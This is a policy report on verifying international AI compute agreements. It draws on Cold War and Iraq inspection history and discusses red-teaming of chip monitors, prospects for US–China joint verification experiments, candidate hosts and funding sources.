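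By 1994 the three countries were negotiating "Rules of the Road", which included a two-day limit on visits and a requirement to agree on the aims of each visit in advance. Slides for a talk on the history of the Soviet program, published by CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, describe these demands as a way of blocking access. Russian negotiators insisted on settling the rules and a list of definitions before anyone could visit a military site. The American and British teams never visited a military site, and the talks lapsed in 1996.

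The visits also tested managed access, which Britain had rehearsed at its own secret sites a few years earlier. In March 1994, a Russian team visited Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool that had packaged anthrax vaccine. With help from British officials, the company easily handled the Russians' requests and showed that it had no part in a weapons program. But Kelly concludes that limited access failed in Russia because it needs a high level of cooperation, and that abusing it only adds to suspicion. The British rehearsals had given an accurate picture of what an honest host could do, but were little help in predicting how a dishonest one would behave. The official reports of the visits remained classified, so outsiders have to rely heavily on Kelly's judgment.

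The visits did confirm Pasechnik's account of the places the teams saw, including aerosol test chambers and space for machines to fill weapons. Several inspectors later applied what they had learned to their work in Iraq. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later defected and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the inspectors.

But the visits did not lead to a lasting system of inspections. A Russian visit to two Pfizer sites in the United States went ahead only after Vice President Al Gore intervened, and it alarmed the whole American drug industry. Kelly thinks this contributed to the US decision in July 2001 to reject a draft verification protocol for the convention. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that in December 2001, less than two hours before the end of a conference on the convention, the American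 delegation proposed shutting down the group that had negotiated the protocol. Dando and Whitby (2025) still thought the convention was unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

### The gaps for AI

Undeclared chips are the closest parallel to Iraq's hidden program, and Lucid Computing acknowledges that its testbed cannot provide evidence about them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Their view of satellite searches rests on a single analysis, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, and which provides little evidence about owners who are trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*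 (2026) noted that nobody had seriously investigated how easily outsiders could detect an underwater site.

A small pilot can also miss problems that appear at larger scale. Lucid's 16 chips will accumulate 24 chip-years of operation if they run for the whole 18-month project. A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches that total in about two hours, so a fault too rare to appear during the pilot could still occur several times a day in the cluster. Problems that arise only when thousands of machines work together would not appear in the pilot. Baker and colleagues also warn that precise monitoring might need a separate device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

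A state could also buy copies of the monitoring equipment and practice defeating them in secret. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding verification devices to AI chips, says that the devices' enclosures would have to withstand highly motivated states. Few red teams have experience with such an opponent. Many of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said the problem differed from their usual work because the chip designer, the manufacturer and the data center operator might all be helping the government cheat.

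Suppose each new idea for an attack has a 1 in 500 chance of working. A red team with time to try 50 ideas would have about a 10% chance of finding one that works. A state that tried 2,000 on its own copies of the equipment would have a 98% chance, and the verifier would never see the failures. Limiting the state's access to the equipment would help, but a host usually wants to examine any device before allowing it into its data center.

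A method can also go out of date between the trial and the treaty. Baker and colleagues note that taps between AI chips are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. If a new generation of chips encrypted those links, a tap that had passed every test might become useless. Better training methods would also let a state train an equally capable model with less hardware. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, inspectors who could barely detect a run on 10,000 chips would need to detect one on 1,250 chips three years later. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that verification therefore has to be continuous, not a one-off certificate.

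### False confidence, coaching and delay

A government that takes a trial's detection rate at face value may badly underestimate the risk of cheating. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance its rival is cheating. If a method that catches 90% of violations then finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the method would catch only 30% of this rival's violations, the chance is still about 15%. The government might cut back its spying and satellite monitoring because of a result that should have reassured it only slightly.

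Distrust can also last too long. Baute recalls that by 2002, after four years without inspections in Iraq, many policymakers paid more attention to alarming claims on television than to the IAEA's technical reports. The inspectors had learned much since missing Iraq's nuclear weapons program in the 1980s, but people who believed that inspections don't work were more likely to remember the failure.

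A joint trial might also teach the other side how to cheat, since its experts would learn what the instruments measure and how large a discrepancy triggers an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system so that outsiders can test them, and keeping the rest secret. Secrecy works better for a country's own satellites and informants than for equipment inside the host's data center, which the host will want to understand. Each side could attack a copy of the shared equipment in private and keep the results to itself, although each would then know of weaknesses that the other might not.

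Delay is easier to guard against. Organizers can set an end date and default rules before the trial begins, so that neither side gains by arguing over definitions. They should also continue other kinds of monitoring during the trial. These steps might have helped the United States and Britain recognize sooner that the talks were not making progress, though they would not have opened Russia's military laboratories.

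### How far the replies go

Supporters of trials can reply that failures carry over better than successes. If a method fails when the host is helping, it is unlikely to do better when the host is cheating. Field Test 34, for example, gave good reason not to base a treaty on looking at weapons only from the outside. But a failure may rule out only one version of a method. Britain's early practice inspections went badly, but the organizers then found a better procedure.

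This reply works well for the problem of scale, because a system that overwhelms its operators with false alarms on two servers isn't ready for 100,000 chips. It also partly justifies using weak red teams, since a state could find any attack that they find. It helps little with undeclared chips, because a trial at a declared site doesn't include a search for them and so can't reveal a failure to find them.

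The other main reply is that no single check has to be perfect if a cheater must get past several. Three independent checks that each catch 60% of violations would together catch about 94%. If a skilled opponent cut each check's rate to 30%, the three together would still catch about 66%. Baker and colleagues add that the checks can protect each other, because defeating a technical check takes people who might reveal the scheme. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many employees would normally know about a change to a chip's design and that it would leave a paper trail.

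Layered verification is the best answer to secret attacks and the only one of these replies that addresses undeclared chips. But the calculation fails if one method of evasion defeats every check. A training run at a hidden site would evade network taps, power meters and recomputation, so at least one layer has to cover sites outside the declared data centers. In both Iraq and the Soviet Union, people with inside knowledge eventually supplied crucial evidence. But the Soviet scientist Pasechnik defected 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, and a 90-day training run would be over long before such a defector came forward.

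Neither reply does much to address rapid change, since a new generation of chips could affect several layers at once. The verifier would have to repeat the trials on the new hardware, ideally before operators install it in large numbers.

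## Prospects for a joint US–China experiment on AI verification

The United States and China have not announced any agreement to run a joint experiment on AI verification. They have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Researchers from both countries have begun to work out what a shared approach to verification might involve.

### What the two governments have agreed

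*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) records one official US–China meeting dedicated to AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed only after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

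The first session of the US–China AI dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text had "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

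The official remark closest to verification came on November 10, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would let each government learn how the other tests models, but would not give it access to the other's models or data centers.

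Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but Bessent described only safeguards on military use. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for US–China coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

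As of early December, neither government appears to have announced results from the November dialogue. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

### What researchers from both countries propose

Unofficial contacts have been steadier. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held talks on AI with American experts since 2019. In the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 people worked through scenarios to compare ways of managing risk and clarify what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). A student prize essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), argues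 that joint research on AI governance grew during Trump's second term even as cooperation on policy broke down.

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. The paper draws on past cooperation and examines how to turn a broad goal for AI governance into a concrete claim that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches to verification, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

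Most of the methods now on trial seem to fall under oversight, proof or infrastructure. Inspections, interviews and outside tests of models are oversight. Cryptographic commitments and recomputation offer something like proof, and network taps and power sensors are infrastructure. Verifying a promise to run only inference would probably require all three. Taps would record the traffic, recomputation would show what it contained, and inspectors would check that nobody had run a cable around the taps.

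Shih and colleagues also discuss how to conduct verification research that both countries would trust. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and companies. The paper gives Chinese and American specialists a common set of terms for designing an experiment, though it commits neither government to anything.

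Bucknall and colleagues ask more broadly whether rivals can work together on AI safety without harming themselves. They see four main dangers. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the weaker side catch up. It could expose secrets, such as the contents of a test about biological weapons. A partner could also plant a backdoor in jointly built equipment. After considering four areas of research, Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. A better network tap, for example, doesn't make anyone's model more capable. Two members of the group later worked on the Safe AI Forum paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

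Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that governments are wrong to try to rebuild trust before they cooperate. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together which capabilities to test, what evidence to require, and how outsiders can check a model without seeing its weights. American institutions set most of the standards for judging dangerous models, and Dong thinks Washington uses those standards partly to protect American firms and justify export controls. China would therefore have little reason to join an experiment that simply applied an American test.

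Dong's colleague Xiao Qian (2026) also sees a role for technical work, arguing in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an essay for *Foreign Policy*, that talks can build technical confidence even though they won't end the rivalry. Xiao notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, have recently spoken publicly about safety testing and responsible release. Cankaya had earlier found, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, that most leading Chinese companies were not publicly expressing serious concern about AI risks, but was unsure whether this reflected their views or only caution. Neither Dong nor Xiao, both scholars at Tsinghua, speaks for the Chinese government.

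### Three possible experiments

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for a joint US–Chinese experiment. The three outlines below differ mainly in how much each side would have to reveal.

The easiest joint experiment would be for both governments to download the same open-weight model and test it in their own laboratories. This fits what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries make progress separately because a binding agreement is probably out of reach for now. The governments would first agree on, say, 500 tasks and the number of attempts allowed at each. Each laboratory would send the other a cryptographic commitment to its results before either revealed them.

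Even with identical methods, chance would make the scores differ a little. If the laboratories got different results on 50 of the 500 tasks by chance alone, each should come out ahead on about half of the 50. A net difference of 16 tasks or more, just over 3 percentage points of the total score, would occur only about 3% of the time. A gap that large would suggest that the laboratories had run the test differently, and they could look for the cause without either accusing the other of cheating.

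The first round would only compare tests, but a second could add verification. Each side would run the model on its own computers, let the other side send it questions, and sometimes secretly switch to a fine-tuned copy. The other side would try to identify the switches from the answers alone. This resembles checking that a data center is running the model its operator declared, except that the host would be cheating under agreed rules.

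In a more ambitious experiment, engineers from both countries would build a monitor together and install it on a few servers in a third country. The servers could use older AI chips that both sides already know well, and a local operator could run them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. It lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, and the country being observed may inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight or insist on supplying the aircraft. A country hosting AI monitors might want similar rights.

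In a joint experiment, each side could attach its own network tap to the same cable. The two taps should produce the same fingerprints of the traffic, but small faults would cause disagreements. A cable carrying 100 billion bits a second in 1,500-byte packets transmits about 8 million packets a second. If each tap missed one packet in a billion, there would be about 1,400 disagreements a day even if nobody cheated. Both governments would learn from the experiment how many such disagreements to expect under a real agreement.

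The experiment closest to a real agreement would test a claim that a small cluster does only inference. As in the 1988 US–Soviet experiment, each country would host once and inspect once. A control team would plant short training runs for the inspectors to find. If each cluster had 64 chips running an open-weight model, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the chips could do at most about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. That is a fifth of the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so even a host that cheated for all 90 days could do little harm.

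| Experiment | What each side would reveal | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel tests of an open model | Some test questions and methods | Whether both governments reach the same result, and whether they notice a switched model |
| Joint monitor in a third country | How its engineers build and attack monitoring equipment | Whether both sides accept the same device, and how often it fails without cheating |
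| Inference-only claim on each side's cluster | The cluster's layout, software and normal traffic | Whether foreign inspectors can catch hidden training at a working site |

In the last experiment, the American team might learn a good deal about Huawei's progress if China chose a cluster of Huawei chips, because the team would need some of those chips and their software for recomputation. China could avoid revealing this by choosing Nvidia chips, but a real agreement would have to cover both kinds of chip.

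### How the conditions compare with 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment started from an agreed numerical limit. The clearest commitment Trump and Xi have made on AI concerns human involvement in military decisions, which would make a poor subject for a first experiment. Bessent described the commitment once as covering any military decision and once as covering only major operations, so inspectors would not know which decisions to check. A satellite or a network tap couldn't show whether an officer had considered a decision or just pressed a button. The two governments have not adopted the limits that would be easier to check, such as a ban on large training runs at known sites.

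The technology is also much less mature than CORRTEX was. In 1988 each government owned its test site and everything on it, whereas American AI companies own or rent most of the clusters that an agreement would cover. A university or government laboratory could provide 64 chips more easily, but the two countries would then learn little about how a company would protect its secrets.

An AI experiment would be easier in some ways than the 1988 nuclear experiment. Foreign teams wouldn't need to spend ten weeks at a nuclear test site. The control team would also know exactly when hidden training had taken place, whereas in 1988 even the host could only estimate the true yield.

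The hardest condition to judge is whether both governments would expect to gain. A War on the Rocks article considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Both might want it if they expected AI development to continue, thought that a small lead would not last, and cared more about avoiding an emergency response to a surprise than about keeping their own work secret. If either believed that a short lead could bring lasting dominance, it would have good reason to hide its work. The same beliefs would affect a government's interest in a joint experiment, but less strongly, because the experiment would not involve its most advanced work.

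Scientists set up the unofficial seismic stations of 1986 before the US and Soviet governments had agreed on an experiment. AI researchers could similarly start with the parallel tests or the joint monitor before their governments reach an agreement, provided those governments did not object. The inference-only trial would probably need official approval in both countries, because foreign inspectors would visit working sites.

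### Objections and replies

**Technology could leak.** *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation. In a joint experiment, engineers from both countries would work together on equipment that one country might later want to defeat.

The designs above limit this risk by using published models and ordinary hardware. Rival countries have also shared more sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited from avoiding accidents, and that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. A simple network tap might meet the same conditions, but one that depended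 on details of the newest chips probably would not.

Export controls could block a joint experiment. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Moving the experiment to a third country would therefore not be enough to avoid the restrictions. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne.

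Using older chips would help. Having a local operator run the servers would also help, because the Chinese team would then need to examine only the monitor. Sharing technical knowledge may cause more trouble than supplying chips. Bucknall and colleagues cite encryption software as an example of an item on the American control list, and a tap that fingerprints and signs traffic relies on cryptography, so the American team might need legal permission to explain its design. The parallel tests would raise fewer such problems, since the model would already be public.

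MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support the talks but want to keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. They prefer an exchange of technical practices to anything like arms control. The parallel tests would fit within those limits, but an inference-only trial with foreign inspectors would look much like arms control. They also recommend that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. The talks that led to the 1988 experiment included technical experts.

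Bessent says American developers must keep their lead because that lead is the best defense against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. He also thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. On that view, the United States has more to lose from a joint experiment, because a close look at the other side's methods would help China more.

Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reply that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible reply to an American critic, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to be wary. A government short of advanced chips might not want a rival to see how it copes. Equal access would make an experiment fairer, though each side might still think it had revealed more than it learned.

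**The US government may not want any limits on AI that would need verifying.** In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Center for American Progress had urged the two presidents to start working on how to slow the most advanced AI development, but in their September statements they announced only the dialogue and the incident channel.

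A joint experiment would not impose any limits, so a president who opposes new rules could still approve it. Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, partly because China might carry on, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. An experiment might help, because a reliable way for Washington to tell whether China had paused would remove part of that difficulty.

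It is much less clear that such a method would change the decision. Cankaya reports that there is no consensus on how much a tested, ready verification system would affect what governments do. The 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests went unratified for 16 years, and a lack of good measurements was probably not the main reason.

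## Who could host and pay for AI verification pilots

Very few people could build or attack the equipment for a joint experiment. Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification, in fewer than a dozen projects. He thinks all technical research aimed at international agreements has cost less than £15 million (about $20 million), and perhaps as little as £5 million. He doesn't explain how he reached these figures, and his firm would gain if the British government decided to spend more. His estimates are at least consistent with each other. If an engineer costs £200,000 a year including equipment, 15 engineers cost £3 million a year, and £15 million would pay for five years of their work.

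In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a higher count of barely 50 people working on technical AI verification, by some optimistic measures. That count may include researchers who don't build hardware. About four times as many people went to Jordan in 2014 for an exercise in searching for signs of a simulated nuclear explosion.

### What the AI companies' employees asked for

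On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement in which they asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

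The statement does not use the word "verification", but Amodo and Milton both treat it as a call for verification technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* connects the two by arguing that companies and countries could slow down together only if each could check that the others were doing so. This reading is sensible, but the signers might also have had other tools in mind, such as agreed thresholds for slowing down.

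A list of signers saved on the first day by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 entries, of which 267 were anonymous and 533 were from people who worked at Anthropic. By August 2 there were 1,324 signers, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough estimate that the early signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, but it does not commit anyone to provide money or machines.

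### What a host has to supply

A host needs AI chips that do real work, in servers that engineers may open and rewire. Rented cloud computing is of limited use because tenants can't rewire the servers. IFP says that one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. Such a cluster may cost more than the field has spent in total so far.

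The host also needs the legal right to let outsiders in, which usually means consent from everyone whose models or data are on the machines. Its security staff should be able to attack the equipment as a hostile state would. The host should not depend on the firms whose products it tests. If the results are meant to support an agreement between the United States and China, both governments must be willing to send people there and believe their findings.

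No candidate does well on all five counts:

| Candidate host | Working clusters | Legal access | Security expertise | Independence from builders | Acceptable to both the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute with Britain's cyber agency | Public supercomputers | Needs consent at company sites | Strong | Fairly good | Doubtful for China |
| US standards bodies and national laboratories | Large government machines | Good at their own sites | Strong | Fairly good | Unlikely for China |
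| AI companies | The largest | Good at sites they own | Good, but short of a state's | Poor | Only as one half of an exchange |
| Universities | Mostly small | Good at their own sites | Limited | Usually good | Often |
| Switzerland or Singapore | Moderate | Good at public sites | Good, on a smaller scale | Good | Best prospect |
| International bodies | None of their own | Depends on member states | Borrowed from members | Good | Possible |

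Britain's AISI has the strongest case for hosting an early trial. Milton says it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. AISI says its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre, which would help with attacks, is part of GCHQ. But GCHQ works closely with Washington, so AISI's link to it would make Chinese engineers reluctant to bring equipment there.

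AISI has other weaknesses as a host. In July it left a hacking exercise running for days without live monitoring, which a foreign partner would ask about. Many of its staff came from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These hires bring rare expertise but also personal ties to companies AISI may have to criticize. Companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily, though eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the government has not ruled out requiring it by law.

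In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has experience writing tests that competing companies accept. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a program that grades models on data it does not share elsewhere. The national laboratories have secure sites, large computers and experience building arms control instruments, including CORRTEX. China would probably not accept the laboratories' verdict on a shared device, but it might not have to, because an American laboratory could host only the American half of an exchange, as in 1988.

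IFP wants CAISI, the part of the same institute that tests AI models, to lead a verification consortium together with industry. It argues that rival companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads, and that officials know best which claims an international agreement would need to check. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers the more extreme case of the US government taking over development of the most advanced AI, and recommends that such a project include its own verification team. The team would have access to the most important clusters but would work for the organization that foreign inspectors most wanted to check.

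AI companies would have to host the largest tests, because nobody else has clusters of 100,000 chips that hold real trade secrets. Universities are better suited to bench tests. They are used to publishing, but IFP notes that much of the necessary equipment is too expensive for a single university laboratory, and few campuses could keep out a foreign intelligence service. The research institute that hosts Lucid Computing's testbed is a useful middle option between the two because it has clusters and a government-funded red team.

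Switzerland and Singapore would be easier for both Washington and Beijing to accept. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Geneva is due to host an AI summit in 2027. Singapore helped lead the first joint test by the international network of AI institutes, but American officials may be wary of it until someone establishes where Megaspeed's missing chips went. US export rules could also limit what Chinese engineers may do with American chips in either country.

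An international body would give the pilots legitimacy but would have to borrow almost everything else. The test-ban organization has run large exercises for a treaty that is still not in force, but it exists only because states had already signed that treaty. AI has no equivalent organization, though the network of AI institutes comes closest. Beaumont said in a release from Britain's technology department, DSIT, that governments' evaluation of AI has to be global because companies develop and use it globally. China, however, was not a founding member of the network.

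### Milton's proposal for Britain

Milton addressed his proposal to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in August 2026. He wants AISI to start by reviewing existing pilots, including Amodo's, and publishing its findings. The review would require staff time but no outside grants. AISI would also ask AI developers which claims they most want to be able to prove. It would then set up its own verification team, award grants to other groups, and host joint experiments with companies and foreign governments.

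The experiments would take place in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government is trying to speed up the construction of data centers, and on public machines such as Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,000 AI chips. The government could open up Isambard fairly easily, but many of its users are academics with few secrets to protect. A commercial data center in a Growth Zone would be a more realistic test because it would have secrets like those of a real inspection site, but its operator and customers would have to agree to the experiments.

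Milton thinks a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead, and that Britain could organize international experiments in 2027. He also hopes British companies will eventually sell verification equipment to data centers everywhere. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have responded publicly. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that ministers want to share AISI's methods more widely, but that plan is for evaluating models.

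The proposal is a good way to test whether a monitor can withstand a skilled attack, which is the evidence the field most lacks. It would provide less evidence about whether China would accept the monitor.

IFP suggests a "grand challenge" to run adversarial tests without relying on a single host. Several teams, which could include national institutes and AI companies, would each receive a cluster of under one megawatt and make mock agreements about how to use the chips. The organizers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another had broken one.

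Such a contest would cost much more than Milton's project if the organizers had to buy the hardware. By Epoch AI's power figures, a full megawatt supports about 400 chips in Nvidia's GB200 system. Those chips fill five or six racks and would cost about $17 million at $3 million a rack. Four teams with a megawatt each would need nearly $70 million of equipment. Giving each team one rack would cut the total to $12 million, but the teams could not test problems that appear only between racks. IFP hopes that companies will lend or donate the machines.

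### Who pays now

Philanthropic foundations are the most visible funders. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million for technology that makes it easier to check how people use AI chips, and mentions a US–China treaty as one application. Longview will also pay for red teams and tamper-resistant enclosures.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026. According to a listing of it, typical grants were $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and covered many subjects besides verification. The foundation expects its giving in this area to grow. It later advertised an incubator for people who want to start organizations working on problems such as verification, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The same summary mentions quick research grants from the workshop's organizers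 and a $10,000 payment from IFP for each winning proposal on verification or evaluation. That payment would cover writing a plan but barely one AI chip's share of the price of a rack.

Public money mostly goes to related research rather than verification pilots. AISI has more than £15 million in grant funding for AI safety research in general. The *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) from ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, offered £100,000 to £3 million per project for work on trust between AI agents. Some of the cryptography from that work might be useful in a treaty monitor, but the program isn't meant to test one.

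These sums could pay for bench tests and small pilots, but not for an attack on a large site or even four full-sized clusters in IFP's contest. IFP therefore wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would cover far more than verification, as well as research programs at DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It cites Project Vela, in which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Harack and colleagues argue that funding research before there is a treaty can lower the cost of verification and reduce the security worries that stop states from agreeing to it.

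### What the disarmament partnerships suggest

The British–Norwegian program consisted of government laboratories in two countries and an independent observer, with no central organization. Even with this simple structure, the first visit to the mock weapons site came nearly two years after the program began. Because there were only two members, they could easily swap roles, so each country learned what the other side of an inspection was like.

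The Quad had four members, two with nuclear weapons and two without. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the US State Department and the nonprofit NTI launched in 2014, is much larger. Germany and France organized its NuDiVe exercises, and other countries sent participants. This let many countries gain some experience of inspections without all having to agree on every detail. But none of these partnerships set teams from rival nuclear powers against each other.

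An AI verification program could start with Britain and one country that is not a close American ally, perhaps Switzerland or Singapore. The two would take turns hosting and inspecting. Other countries could send observers, and later their own teams. American and Chinese specialists might find it easier to join a program with two years of published results than to design a new one together.

### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

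A builder that pays for the test of its own product can pick a lenient tester, narrow the questions or end the contract after a bad result. Tests of AI models already have this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. A similar body for verification equipment could collect a fee from each builder and choose the red team itself.

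Recent policy in Washington still lets AI companies hire their own auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, December 6, 2026) reported that AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Outside experts had already told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

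Milton's request that AISI review Amodo's pilot avoids part of the conflict of interest, because Amodo would not pay the reviewers. A government's approval would still be valuable to the firm, so AISI should offer competitors the same review. Donors can also be biased. For example, a foundation that wants a treaty may be slow to publicize evidence that a method doesn't work.

Prizes for successful attacks give testers a reason to be tough, but only if the prizes are large enough. Suppose each attack idea has a 1 in 500 chance of working and costs $1,000 to try. A team paid only for success would need a prize of more than $500,000 to expect a profit. A state that wanted to cheat would readily spend that much. IFP's contest addresses this by also giving teams a research budget in advance.

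Government red teams have a different conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a network tap might want to keep it secret and use it later to cheat or to spy on the rival's data centers. Milton thinks early development should happen in public, but he wants the serious attacks done by the people most used to keeping such flaws secret.

Too much secrecy also keeps other researchers from learning from the trials. Field Test 34 found serious problems with warhead inspections in 1967, but outsiders could not read about them for about two decades. Publishing every detail of a successful attack would help a cheat, at least until engineers had fixed the flaw. A joint trial could require each red team to report every flaw to both governments simultaneously and publish the details after an agreed repair period. Nobody could fully enforce this rule, but if both countries planned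 to install the same device, an agency that hid a flaw would risk the other side finding it.
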